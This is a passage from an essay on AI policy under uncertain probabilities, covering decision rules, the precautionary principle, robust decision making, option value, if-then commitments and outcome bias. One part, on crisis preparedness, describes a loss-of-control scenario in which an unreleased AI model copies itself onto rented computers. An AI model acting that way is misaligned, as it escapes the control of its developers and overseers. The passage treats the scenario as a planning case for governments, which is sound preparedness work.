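Most decision theorists regard this aversion to ambiguity as a mistake, according to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018). On the standard Bayesian view, a person should have one credence for each claim, revise it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the official thinks the true chance of disruption is equally likely to be 2 or 38 percent, and can spend 5 on a programme that would prevent a loss of 50. If the chance is 2 percent, the programme saves 1 on average and she is 4 worse off. If it is 38 percent, the programme saves 19 and she is 14 better off. These average to a gain of 5, the same as if the chance were known to be 20 percent, so a Bayesian making a single decision needs only the average credence.

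Ambiguity can still matter to a Bayesian when several events depend on the same unknown. Suppose ten professions each have a 20 percent chance of collapsing because of AI, independently of one another. On average two collapse, and the chance that five or more do is about 3 percent. Now suppose the chance is equally likely to be 2 percent for all ten or 38 percent for all ten. The average is still two, but the chance of five or more rises to about 16 percent. A finance ministry that has promised to retrain everyone affected would need a much larger reserve in the second case.

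The rival view is that a credence can be a range. On this view, someone whose evidence supports anything from 2 to 40 percent should report that range, because a single figure of 20 percent would make her look as well informed as an insurer with decades of flood records. If she is offered a ticket that pays $100 if AI upends the economy, she will buy it for $2 or less and sell it for $40 or more, but she may reasonably do neither at prices in between.

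The philosopher Adam Elga objects that such a person can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers her that ticket for $30, and then another for $65 that pays $100 if AI does not upend the economy. Together the tickets cost $95 and pay $100 whatever happens. But she may refuse the first because the chance of disruption could be as low as 2 percent, and the second because the chance of no disruption could be as low as 60 percent. Anyone with a single credence in disruption would buy at least one ticket, since every credence is above 30 percent or below 35 percent. Defenders of ranges reply that she should consider the two offers together and buy both, although she can do that only if she knows the second offer is coming.

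The official has a harder problem in deciding whether to act on a range of estimates, because some of hers are below the programme's action threshold of 10 percent. If they were all above it, she could prepare without choosing among them.

### Three rules for the same decision

If disruption would cost the country 100, as before, these are the average total costs of each option, including the price of the programme:

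| | If the chance is 2% | If it is 20% | If it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Prepare | 6 | 15 | 25 |

If the official's average credence is 20 percent and she maximises expected value, she should prepare, because 15 is less than 20.

She could instead judge each option by the least favourable probability in her range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this worst-case rule in 1989. It explains the choices in Ellsberg's experiment, since a player who assumes the worst about the unknown urn will always choose the known one. The official's least favourable probability is 40 percent. Preparing then costs 25 and doing nothing costs 40, so she should prepare.

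Under minimax regret, the official should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option would have. Preparing costs 4 more than doing nothing if the chance is really 2 percent, while doing nothing costs 15 more than preparing if it is really 40 percent, so the official should again prepare.

She can therefore go ahead without deciding which rule is correct. The rules stop agreeing when the price of the programme or her average credence changes. Her range is 2 to 40 percent throughout the next table.

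| Cost of programme | Average credence | Expected value | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 15 | 20% | Do nothing | Prepare | Do nothing |
| 5 | 8% | Do nothing | Prepare | Prepare |
| 25 | 20% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If preparing costs 15, only an official who follows the worst-case rule should prepare, because she acts as if the chance were 40 percent and will pay up to 20. In a simple choice like this one, an official who minimises regret in effect uses the midpoint of the range, 21 percent, and will pay up to 10.5. So she still prepares in the third row, even though she thinks the lower estimates are much more likely and her average credence has dropped to 8 percent.

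Each rule has a weakness. The official may have little basis for the average she needs to calculate an expected value. The worst-case rule in effect lets the most alarmed adviser set the policy. If another adviser estimates 90 percent and the official can't rule that out, she should then be willing to pay 45. Some people go further and compare only the worst outcomes, ignoring probabilities. They would pay almost 50 for the programme even if the chance of disruption were one in a million.

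The best choice under minimax regret can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the programme costs 12. The official's largest possible regret is 11 if she prepares and 8 if she does nothing, so she should do nothing. Now a colleague mentions a bigger programme that costs 25 and would prevent the whole loss. She shouldn't choose it, because her largest regret would be 23. But it would be the best choice if the chance is 40 percent, so its availability raises her largest regret for doing nothing from 8 to 15. Her largest regret for the original programme is still 11, so she should now choose that one.

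### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain probabilities through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a weak form, that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For the official, this means that the disagreement between 2 and 40 percent does not justify putting off a programme that costs 5. Few people dispute this, but it gives her little help in choosing between that programme and one that costs 15.

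In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until she is sure it is safe may let patients die whom it could have saved. Similarly, the strong principle forbids releasing a powerful AI system that might cause a catastrophe, but it also forbids holding the system back, because that might delay a cure for cancer or give the lead to a less careful developer. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they notice only some of the dangers, usually the new and vivid ones.

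The worst-case rule has a similar problem. Suppose the official's programme, at its original cost of 5, might backfire and do damage of 40, and she can't rule out a 40 percent chance of that. In the worst case, the expected loss from preparing now is 5 + 20 + 16, or 41, compared with 40 for doing nothing. Under the rule, she should therefore do nothing, even if she thinks the chance of backfiring is probably about 5 percent. Worst-case reasoning is often used to argue for acting against AI, but it can equally be used to argue against any action that could itself go badly wrong.

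Defenders of the strong principle have replied by narrowing it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply worst-case reasoning only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. These conditions make the principle much harder to apply to economic disruption, because people care a great deal about higher living standards and better medicine. They fit extinction better, though only if the cautious option guarantees an acceptable result.

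Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, would keep the principle consistent by requiring the same standard of evidence for the harms of a precaution as for the danger it addresses. If scientists can explain how a chemical might cause cancer, and the only argument against restricting it is that some unknown harm might follow, the regulator should restrict it. If there is equally good evidence that the replacement is dangerous, she shouldn't. The principle would then no longer automatically forbid both releasing an AI system and delaying it, though choosing between them would still require comparing the evidence for the dangers of each.

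Sunstein himself thinks that when the worst outcome is disastrous and nobody can assign it a probability, a government may sometimes be right to eliminate it, as long as the government considers the cost and the new dangers of doing so.

### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Other people take the same ignorance as a reason to relax. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes an argument that infers "it'll be fine" directly from "we have literally no idea how it could go". He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about AI extinction risk in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023).

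Cowen points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea where it would lead. He argues that people who try to predict AI's distant effects are therefore likely to fool themselves, and to be too pessimistic. Destruction is easier to describe than how millions of people would adapt to a new technology, so the longer someone thinks about it, the gloomier she becomes. Cowen concludes that we should be agnostic and treat every specific scenario as unlikely.

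He then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't possible. Americans have enjoyed decades of safety and slow technological change, which he expects to end whatever they decide about AI. He argues that since every path is radically uncertain, uncertainty is no reason to reject AI, which at least offers large benefits, including help against other threats to humanity. He doubts that countries could agree to slow down together, and thinks that if America waited, China might take the lead. He also supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

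Alexander says he had trouble finding the strongest version of Cowen's case, so he answers three possible ones. Perhaps Cowen means that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so AI probably won't either. Alexander replies that the result depends on which past cases are counted. More intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and someone who counted those cases would get a chance near 100 percent. Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. Alexander imagines a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, but thinking up more harmless reasons for the visit wouldn't make an attack less likely. Finally, Cowen may mean that the probability of a danger should be treated as zero until someone proves the danger exists. Alexander says people made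 this mistake in early 2020 when they said there was "no evidence" the coronavirus could spread between humans.

Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50 percent chance, has a similar weakness. A person who knows nothing about the future economy could divide the possibilities into "upended" and "not upended", or into "boom", "collapse" and "much the same". If she treats the possibilities in each list as equally likely, the chance of upheaval is one half by the first list and two thirds by the second. People who prefer ranges often point to cases like this. Alexander's objection that "distant" could mean 1 percent or 33 percent is stronger.

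Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* mentions that Cowen replied, and that the two argued partly about whether Alexander had understood him. Alexander mainly answers the claim that the risk is small. He doesn't answer Cowen's claim that there is no safe alternative, which is a serious argument against expecting a ban to make us safe. But if every path is dangerous, we still have to compare the dangers. Cowen does this himself when he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, though it is hard to see how a radical agnostic could know that.

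Cowen also expects disruption, calling AI "very likely to overturn most of our apple carts". Someone who agrees with him has more reason than the official to improve unemployment insurance, since that doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI.

### Robust decision making

When people can't agree on the odds, they may still be able to agree on a measure that works under all of them. A robust option is one that does acceptably well across the whole range of plausible futures. Researchers at RAND developed a method for finding such options around the turn of the millennium and called it robust decision making. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a study from 2000 by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who wanted to know when governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon. The method works as follows:

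1. Build a model that connects policies to results. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy and, through it, one another.
2. Choose the policies to compare. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
3. Set a plausible range for each uncertain input and generate many futures from those ranges. They used a search algorithm to select 1,611 combinations of inputs.
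4. Test every policy in a wide range of futures and record its regret. To keep this manageable, they varied only the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.
5. Identify the conditions under which each policy does well or badly. The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and the new technologies either became much cheaper at scale or taught their users a lot.
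6. Search the remaining futures for cases that contradict the result, improve the policies and repeat.

This method introduces probabilities late, if at all. Robalino and Lempert worked out which odds of severe climate damage would favour each policy, so a reader could find her own estimate on their chart and see which policy it favoured. Lempert and his colleagues say the method reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs, which people then have to weigh for themselves.

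Mogensen and Thorstad raise the concern that a measure of robustness may implicitly be a probability. Suppose an analyst tests the official's programme, at a cost of 5, against 20 possible chances of disruption, from 2 to 40 percent in steps of 2. Preparing is better in 15 of the 20 cases, which sounds robust. But if the analyst spaces the cases by equal ratios instead, so that there are as many between 2 and 4 percent as between 20 and 40, preparing is better in only about 46 percent of them. By choosing the spacing, the analyst in effect decides how much weight to give the low estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad think the concern may be answerable. They also ask why anyone should settle for a policy that is good enough in most futures instead of looking for the best one. They find a possible defence in approval voting, where each voter marks every candidate she finds acceptable and the candidate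 with the most marks wins.

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), also published by RAND, uses robust decision making to test 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures. The futures differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how closely tasks depend on one another. In horizontal automation, machines take over work that people do, while vertical automation improves processes that machines already run. All of the best packages include strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the aim is faster growth or less inequality. It is less clear whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation. That depends mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation would spread without help.

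Sytsma suggests that governments strongly encourage the vertical kind and moderately restrain the horizontal kind, particularly if they want to keep growth at its historical rate while limiting inequality. But Sytsma calls for better ways to tell the two apart within a company or an industry, which a tax authority would need before it could reward one and discourage the other. The results also hold only within Sytsma's model, and a policy that does well for thousands of combinations of inputs can still fail if the model leaves out something important.

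Other groups look for robust options without simulations. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* (2026) describes a two-day meeting in Washington at which 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations considered two very different futures and looked for steps worth taking in both. Ideas with clear support included using taxes and government purchasing to share the wealth from AI. Considering two futures is a much weaker test than considering 1,611, since a measure can succeed in both and fail in a third that nobody discussed. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations to the US government that they call "low-regret".

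Sarma and colleagues advise governments to build up technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems and monitor their progress, which would be useful however fast AI develops. They warn that many such preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives before 2030. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that companies and regulators can tell one another in advance what they would do in an accident, even if they can't agree on how likely it is.

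### Why two forecasts of 20 percent can differ

Suppose the official hears that there is a 20 percent chance of a severe flood and a 20 percent chance that AI will upend the economy. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that she should also ask how much confidence to place in each estimate. They think intelligence agencies use "confidence" too loosely, and they replace it with three questions: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further study.

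Reliable evidence matters most when a decision will harm someone. A jury shouldn't convict a defendant just because people like him are often guilty, even if that makes his guilt very probable. In 2007, the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but he gave the judgement with low confidence because his analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush had said he would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided against an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI on the basis of disputed odds for a similar reason.

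Disagreement among advisers can reveal assumptions that an average of their estimates would hide. When Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA team hunting him said 95 percent and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Obama asked why they differed, and Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons. Disagreement may also make an expensive programme harder for an official to defend in public, because opponents can quote the lowest estimate.

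Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals respond to these distinctions. They gave 223 mid-career officials at the National War College in Washington three imaginary decisions, including whether to send special forces to rescue five hostages. Some read that there was a 60 percent chance the hostages were in the building, and others read 75 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser also randomly varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much the analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their view. Each of these affected how the officials judged the decisions. This suggests that a bare probability leaves out information that decision-makers want, though it doesn't prove that the officials weighed that information correctly.

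The possibility of learning more is the part of confidence that a Bayesian can most easily accept, because it can change the expected value of acting now. When the CIA first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more evidence. By the following spring, the agency had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of delay raised the chance that the people inside would leave, so he ordered the raid. The analysts had been more certain about the Syrian reactor and had agreed more closely, but the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb and they still had ways to study it, so Bush had time to wait.

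Estimates for AI may change quickly, because new models and employment figures appear every few months. But Friedman and Zeckhauser think further study would barely change an estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030. An official who gives both dangers 20 percent therefore has more reason to postpone an expensive decision about AI than one about war, as long as she will still have time to carry it out.

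## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

If the official postpones a decision, she can use whatever she learns in the meantime, but by then it may be too late to prepare. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly in disputes about land and pollution. Comparing average costs and benefits, as she has done so far, leaves out the value of being able to change her mind.

### The value of keeping a choice open

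Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if she is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about developing wild land.

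Suppose a forest would be worth 100 if cleared for farmland. If left standing, it is equally likely to be worth 160, because its plants yield new medicines, or 20. Its average value left standing is 90, so a planner who must decide today should clear it. Now suppose a survey would reveal the forest's value within a year, and clearing it a year later would cost 5 in lost crops. The planner would keep the forest if it turned out to be worth 160, and clear it for 95 if it turned out to be worth 20. Waiting is worth 127.5 on average, which is 27.5 more than clearing the forest now.

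That 27.5 is the option value, what she gains by keeping a choice open until she knows more. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that it depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a delay that teaches the planner something. If the survey would reveal nothing, she would lose a year's crops by waiting, for no benefit.

There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but how the forests were valued mattered considerably more. By contrast, people surveyed about cleaning up a lake in Iowa valued the chance to learn for another year at more than three quarters of what they would pay for the clean-up.

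### Irreversible policies and irreversible harms

Irreversibility can be a reason to wait as well as a reason to act, and Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes both effects. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, so it has a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years even if emissions fall sharply, which is a reason to act now.

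In Pindyck's simplest model, a government decides when to end emissions permanently, while the harm done by each unit of pollution drifts unpredictably. Under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the policy is justified once that harm reaches a certain threshold. The option to wait multiplies the threshold by γ ÷ (γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the future becomes harder to predict. With a discount rate of 4 percent and no expected trend in the harm, the government should wait until the harm is about 40 percent above the ordinary threshold if it typically moves by 10 percent a year, or twice the threshold if it typically moves by 20 percent, which makes γ equal to 2.

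Pollution in this version gradually disperses, so waiting never does permanent damage. If waiting could do permanent damage, the government would have more reason to act early. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one. He counts political inflexibility as part of the economic irreversibility, because governments find it hard to repeal a policy.

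With AI, the choice between acting now and waiting depends partly on how reversible the measure and the harm are. A law that drives AI companies abroad would be hard to undo, since the companies might not return after its repeal. That favours waiting, at least if the danger is a rise in unemployment that the government could still treat later. If a temporary delay would lower the chance of extinction, and the government could lift the delay at any time, the permanence of the harm and the reversibility of the measure both favour acting.

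The speed of AI progress also affects how fast society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity but may also do harm, and a society that learns about the harm over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

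A simplified version shows how that can happen. Suppose using AI widely for a year, before anyone knows whether it is dangerous, would bring a gain of 10 if AI is safe and a loss of 50 if it isn't. At a 20 percent chance of danger, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, a loss of 2. If AI were twice as productive, both figures would double and the average loss would be 4, so there would be more reason to wait and learn first. But if the possible loss were 20 instead of 50, the average would be a gain of 4, and higher productivity would be a reason to hurry. Acemoglu and Lensman add that companies choose badly for society when they don't have to pay for all the damage they cause.

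### Preparing now or waiting for a sign

The official can compare preparing now with waiting as a two-stage decision. Suppose disruption has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cost the country 100. A programme that costs 10 would prevent 80 of that loss if she starts it today. The expected cost of preparing now is therefore 14, made up of 10 for the programme and 4 for the 20 percent chance of losing the remaining 20. The expected cost of doing nothing is 20.

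Alternatively, she can wait for a reliable sign that disruption is coming, such as a sudden wave of office closures, and pay the 10 only if it appears. But late preparation prevents less. If it prevents 40, she has a 20 percent chance of paying 10 and still losing 60, which averages 14, the same as preparing now. She should wait if late preparation would prevent more than 40, and prepare now if it would prevent less.

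Late preparation prevents more of the loss when the lead time, the interval between the sign and the disruption, is longer. In the table, each year of warning lets the programme prevent another 20 of the loss. The last column shows the chance of disruption above which she should prepare now. This threshold is C ÷ (S − L + C), where C is the cost of the programme, S is the loss it prevents if she starts today, and L is the loss it prevents if she waits.

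| Warning before disruption | Late preparation prevents | Average cost of waiting | Prepare now if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 18 | 14% |
| 2 years | 40 | 14 | 20% |
| 3 years | 60 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 years | 80 | 6 | Never |

Without the option to wait, her threshold for acting would be 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5 percent, so a 20 percent chance would justify the programme. With three years' warning, the threshold rises to 33 percent, which gives her a reason to hold off. With one year's warning, the option to wait hardly changes the threshold.

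A worker can use the same reasoning to decide what to do first. She can cut her spending within a month of hearing that her employer plans to replace people with AI, so that can wait. Training as an electrician takes years, and if she waits until she is sure she needs a new trade, thousands of her former colleagues may be applying for the same courses.

The example so far assumes that the sign is perfectly reliable. Under that assumption, waiting costs the official 10 on average if she expects three years' warning. If the sign fails to appear before 40 percent of disruptions, the average cost rises to 14, and waiting is no better than preparing now. The average rises to 14 as well if the sign appears before every disruption but also in half of the cases where nothing happens, because she wastes 10 on each false alarm. With only two years' warning, waiting is no better than preparing now even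 with a perfect sign, so any unreliability is a reason to prepare now.

Missing a disruption is a worse error than responding to a false alarm. If she misses one, she loses the 60 that late preparation would have prevented and saves only the 10 it would have required, a net loss of 50. Responding to a false alarm loses her 10. She should therefore prefer a sign that gives too many false alarms to one that misses too many disruptions.

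### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma" when governments face it. AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

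People who favour waiting can argue that an early rule may quickly become outdated. For example, a rule that regulates AI models only by how much computation developers used to train them could miss some of the most capable systems. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) notes that many recent gains came from methods applied after the initial training, or from letting models compute for longer before they answer. By the time the rule became outdated, companies would have reorganised around it. Progress may also slow. Xavier cites OECD scenarios for 2030 that include a plateau, which the OECD thought the evidence couldn't rule out.

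Waiting can also entrench mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses the early history of the internet to argue that initial design choices shape a technology long afterwards. If the government doesn't make those choices, companies will. The report also argues that evidence should include simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened.

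This seems right to me but incomplete. Simulations are only as reliable as their assumptions, and a government that accepted every modelled disaster as evidence would always have a reason to intervene.

The choice between acting now and waiting is easier for measures that themselves produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues favour whistleblower protection, access for outside evaluators and a system for reporting accidents. Such rules cost little and are easy to repeal. They also make waiting more useful, since postponing a decision achieves little if officials collect no evidence in the meantime.

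### Cheap measures now, triggers for costly ones

The official could also make some preparations now and leave the full programme for later. Suppose she expects two years' warning, so that preparing fully now and waiting both cost 14 on average. For 2, she could upgrade the computers used to pay unemployment benefits and draft the necessary laws, which would let a late programme prevent losses of 60 instead of 40. She would then pay 2 now and face an average cost of 10 later. The total of 12 is lower than the cost of either original option. These early preparations would be worthwhile at any cost below 4.

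To make this work, she needs to agree in advance on a measure and on the observable event that will trigger it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners stop assuming progress will be slow if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would match each measure to the relevant evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, while help for workers can wait for changes in the labour market.

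For example, a law could raise unemployment benefits automatically once unemployment among cognitive workers passes 6 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, the rate passes that level only if AI's effects are extreme. An ordinary recession might also trigger the increase, but higher benefits would be useful then too.

AI companies have adopted a similar approach called "if-then commitments", which Karnofsky has promoted. A company might promise that if one of its models can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then the company will not release that model until safeguards reliably prevent this. People who disagree about whether such a model will exist in 2027 or 2040 can still agree on the promise. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's tests then serve as tripwires instead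 of forecasts.

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to make such plans too, and to work out beforehand what they would need to carry them out. For example, officials could establish who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers tomorrow, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owner to shut them down. They can do this without estimating how likely the event is. Britain's national risk assessment, by contrast, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

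Their method starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each kind, they choose scenarios that differ on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then list 65 things a government might need to be able to do, and ask whether each would apply in a given scenario, whether the government could do it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

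In a pilot covering 13 of the 65 abilities, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. Shutting down a deployed system was useful in fewer scenarios but more often decisive. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 abilities, so a single gap could ruin the response. In the vast majority of cases, the government had to prepare beforehand to be able to use the ability in time. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves, with at most two for each item, and they treat the ranking as tentative. But the result about preparation fits the two-stage example, in which a trigger is of little use to an official who needs four years to respond but has only one.

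### How triggers fail

An official may miss a trigger because her measurements are too slow or too crude. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would come too late if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They add that the leading tests of AI ability often stop being informative within two years, because the best models get nearly everything right. Employment figures remain informative, but they may not change until the disruption has begun. The same delay made confirmed cases a poor trigger for acting on Covid in February 2020.

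People may also dispute whether an event has set off the trigger. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companies have published quite different thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to replace the measure itself when it stops being useful. That advice is sensible, but a company can also avoid an expensive safeguard by arguing that its threshold is out of date.

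Even an undisputed trigger may have no effect. A company that promised in a quiet year to stop training may later find that stopping would mean losing the market to a rival. Mengesha and colleagues think companies usually give in to commercial pressure unless a government can verify and enforce the promise. Xavier would make the agreed controls take effect automatically, which at least puts the burden on whoever wants to switch them off.

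The trigger works only if every step succeeds, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the official's staff notice the sign in time, an 80 percent chance that ministers then accept it, and an 80 percent chance that they then carry out the plan. The probability that the trigger works is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 percent. With three years' warning, waiting is worthwhile only if the trigger works at least 60 percent of the time, so the official should prepare now after all.

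### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a security breach at the company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to stop training earlier in the year.

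The delay will hardly slow AI down, because Anthropic's other research continues. A model from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Anthropic has also said it will try waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland expects this wait to matter more. If the company kept it up as progress accelerated, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

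However, two or three days is a poor measure of what the six weeks are worth. A company can't get stolen model weights back, so security work is worth much more before the model exists than after a theft. The benefit depends on how much safer the model becomes, and outsiders can't easily check that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

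Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks AI companies can make the risks very small if they slow down and take care, and that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. If evidence arrives as slowly as Lifland expects, researchers would learn very little from a six-week delay.

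A company that waits alone also can't keep the world's options open. Another commenter on the post imagined that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company leads and 60 percent if someone else does, so the careful company would double the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 percent by stopping. Any company that considers itself careful could use this argument to justify continuing, but it explains why 1,386 employees of AI companies addressed a statement to the US government in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress everywhere at once, so that society would have "the option to buy time". Countries would probably need years to agree on how to verify a slowdown, so a government that wants that option by 2030 has to start work before it knows whether it will use it.

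## False alarms and how to judge a warning afterwards

Suppose the official acts on five independent warnings, each of a 20 percent chance of disaster. On average, four of them will come to nothing. The chance that all five will is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If each programme costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 50, she spends 25 in total and prevents an average loss of 50. But about one time in three she prevents nothing, even though every decision was right.

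A colleague who dismissed all five warnings would usually look wiser. He would be right about four of them on average, and roughly a third of the time he would have a perfect record. When no harmful event follows one of the official's warnings, the press can accurately call it a false alarm, but that doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

### Outcome bias

People show outcome bias when they let the result of a decision affect their opinion of its quality, even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. On those figures, he can expect nearly 14 more years with the operation and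 10 without.

On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version. The gap grew to between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave lower ratings when the patient died.

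It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, which is why governments investigate space-shuttle accidents and not successful launches. To judge a false alarm fairly, we therefore need a good record of what people knew when they raised it. The American swine flu programme of 1976 has one of the best such records.

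### Swine flu at Fort Dix

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the swine flu programme from official files and interviews, at the request of the cabinet secretary who had inherited it. The events began in January 1976, when many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. In February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious disease, found that he and several others had a flu virus that normally infects pigs.

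Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Many experts also thought that pandemics came roughly every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory in 1976, has since rejected that theory. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), he counts four recognised pandemics from 1890 to 1968, separated by 28, 39 and 11 years.

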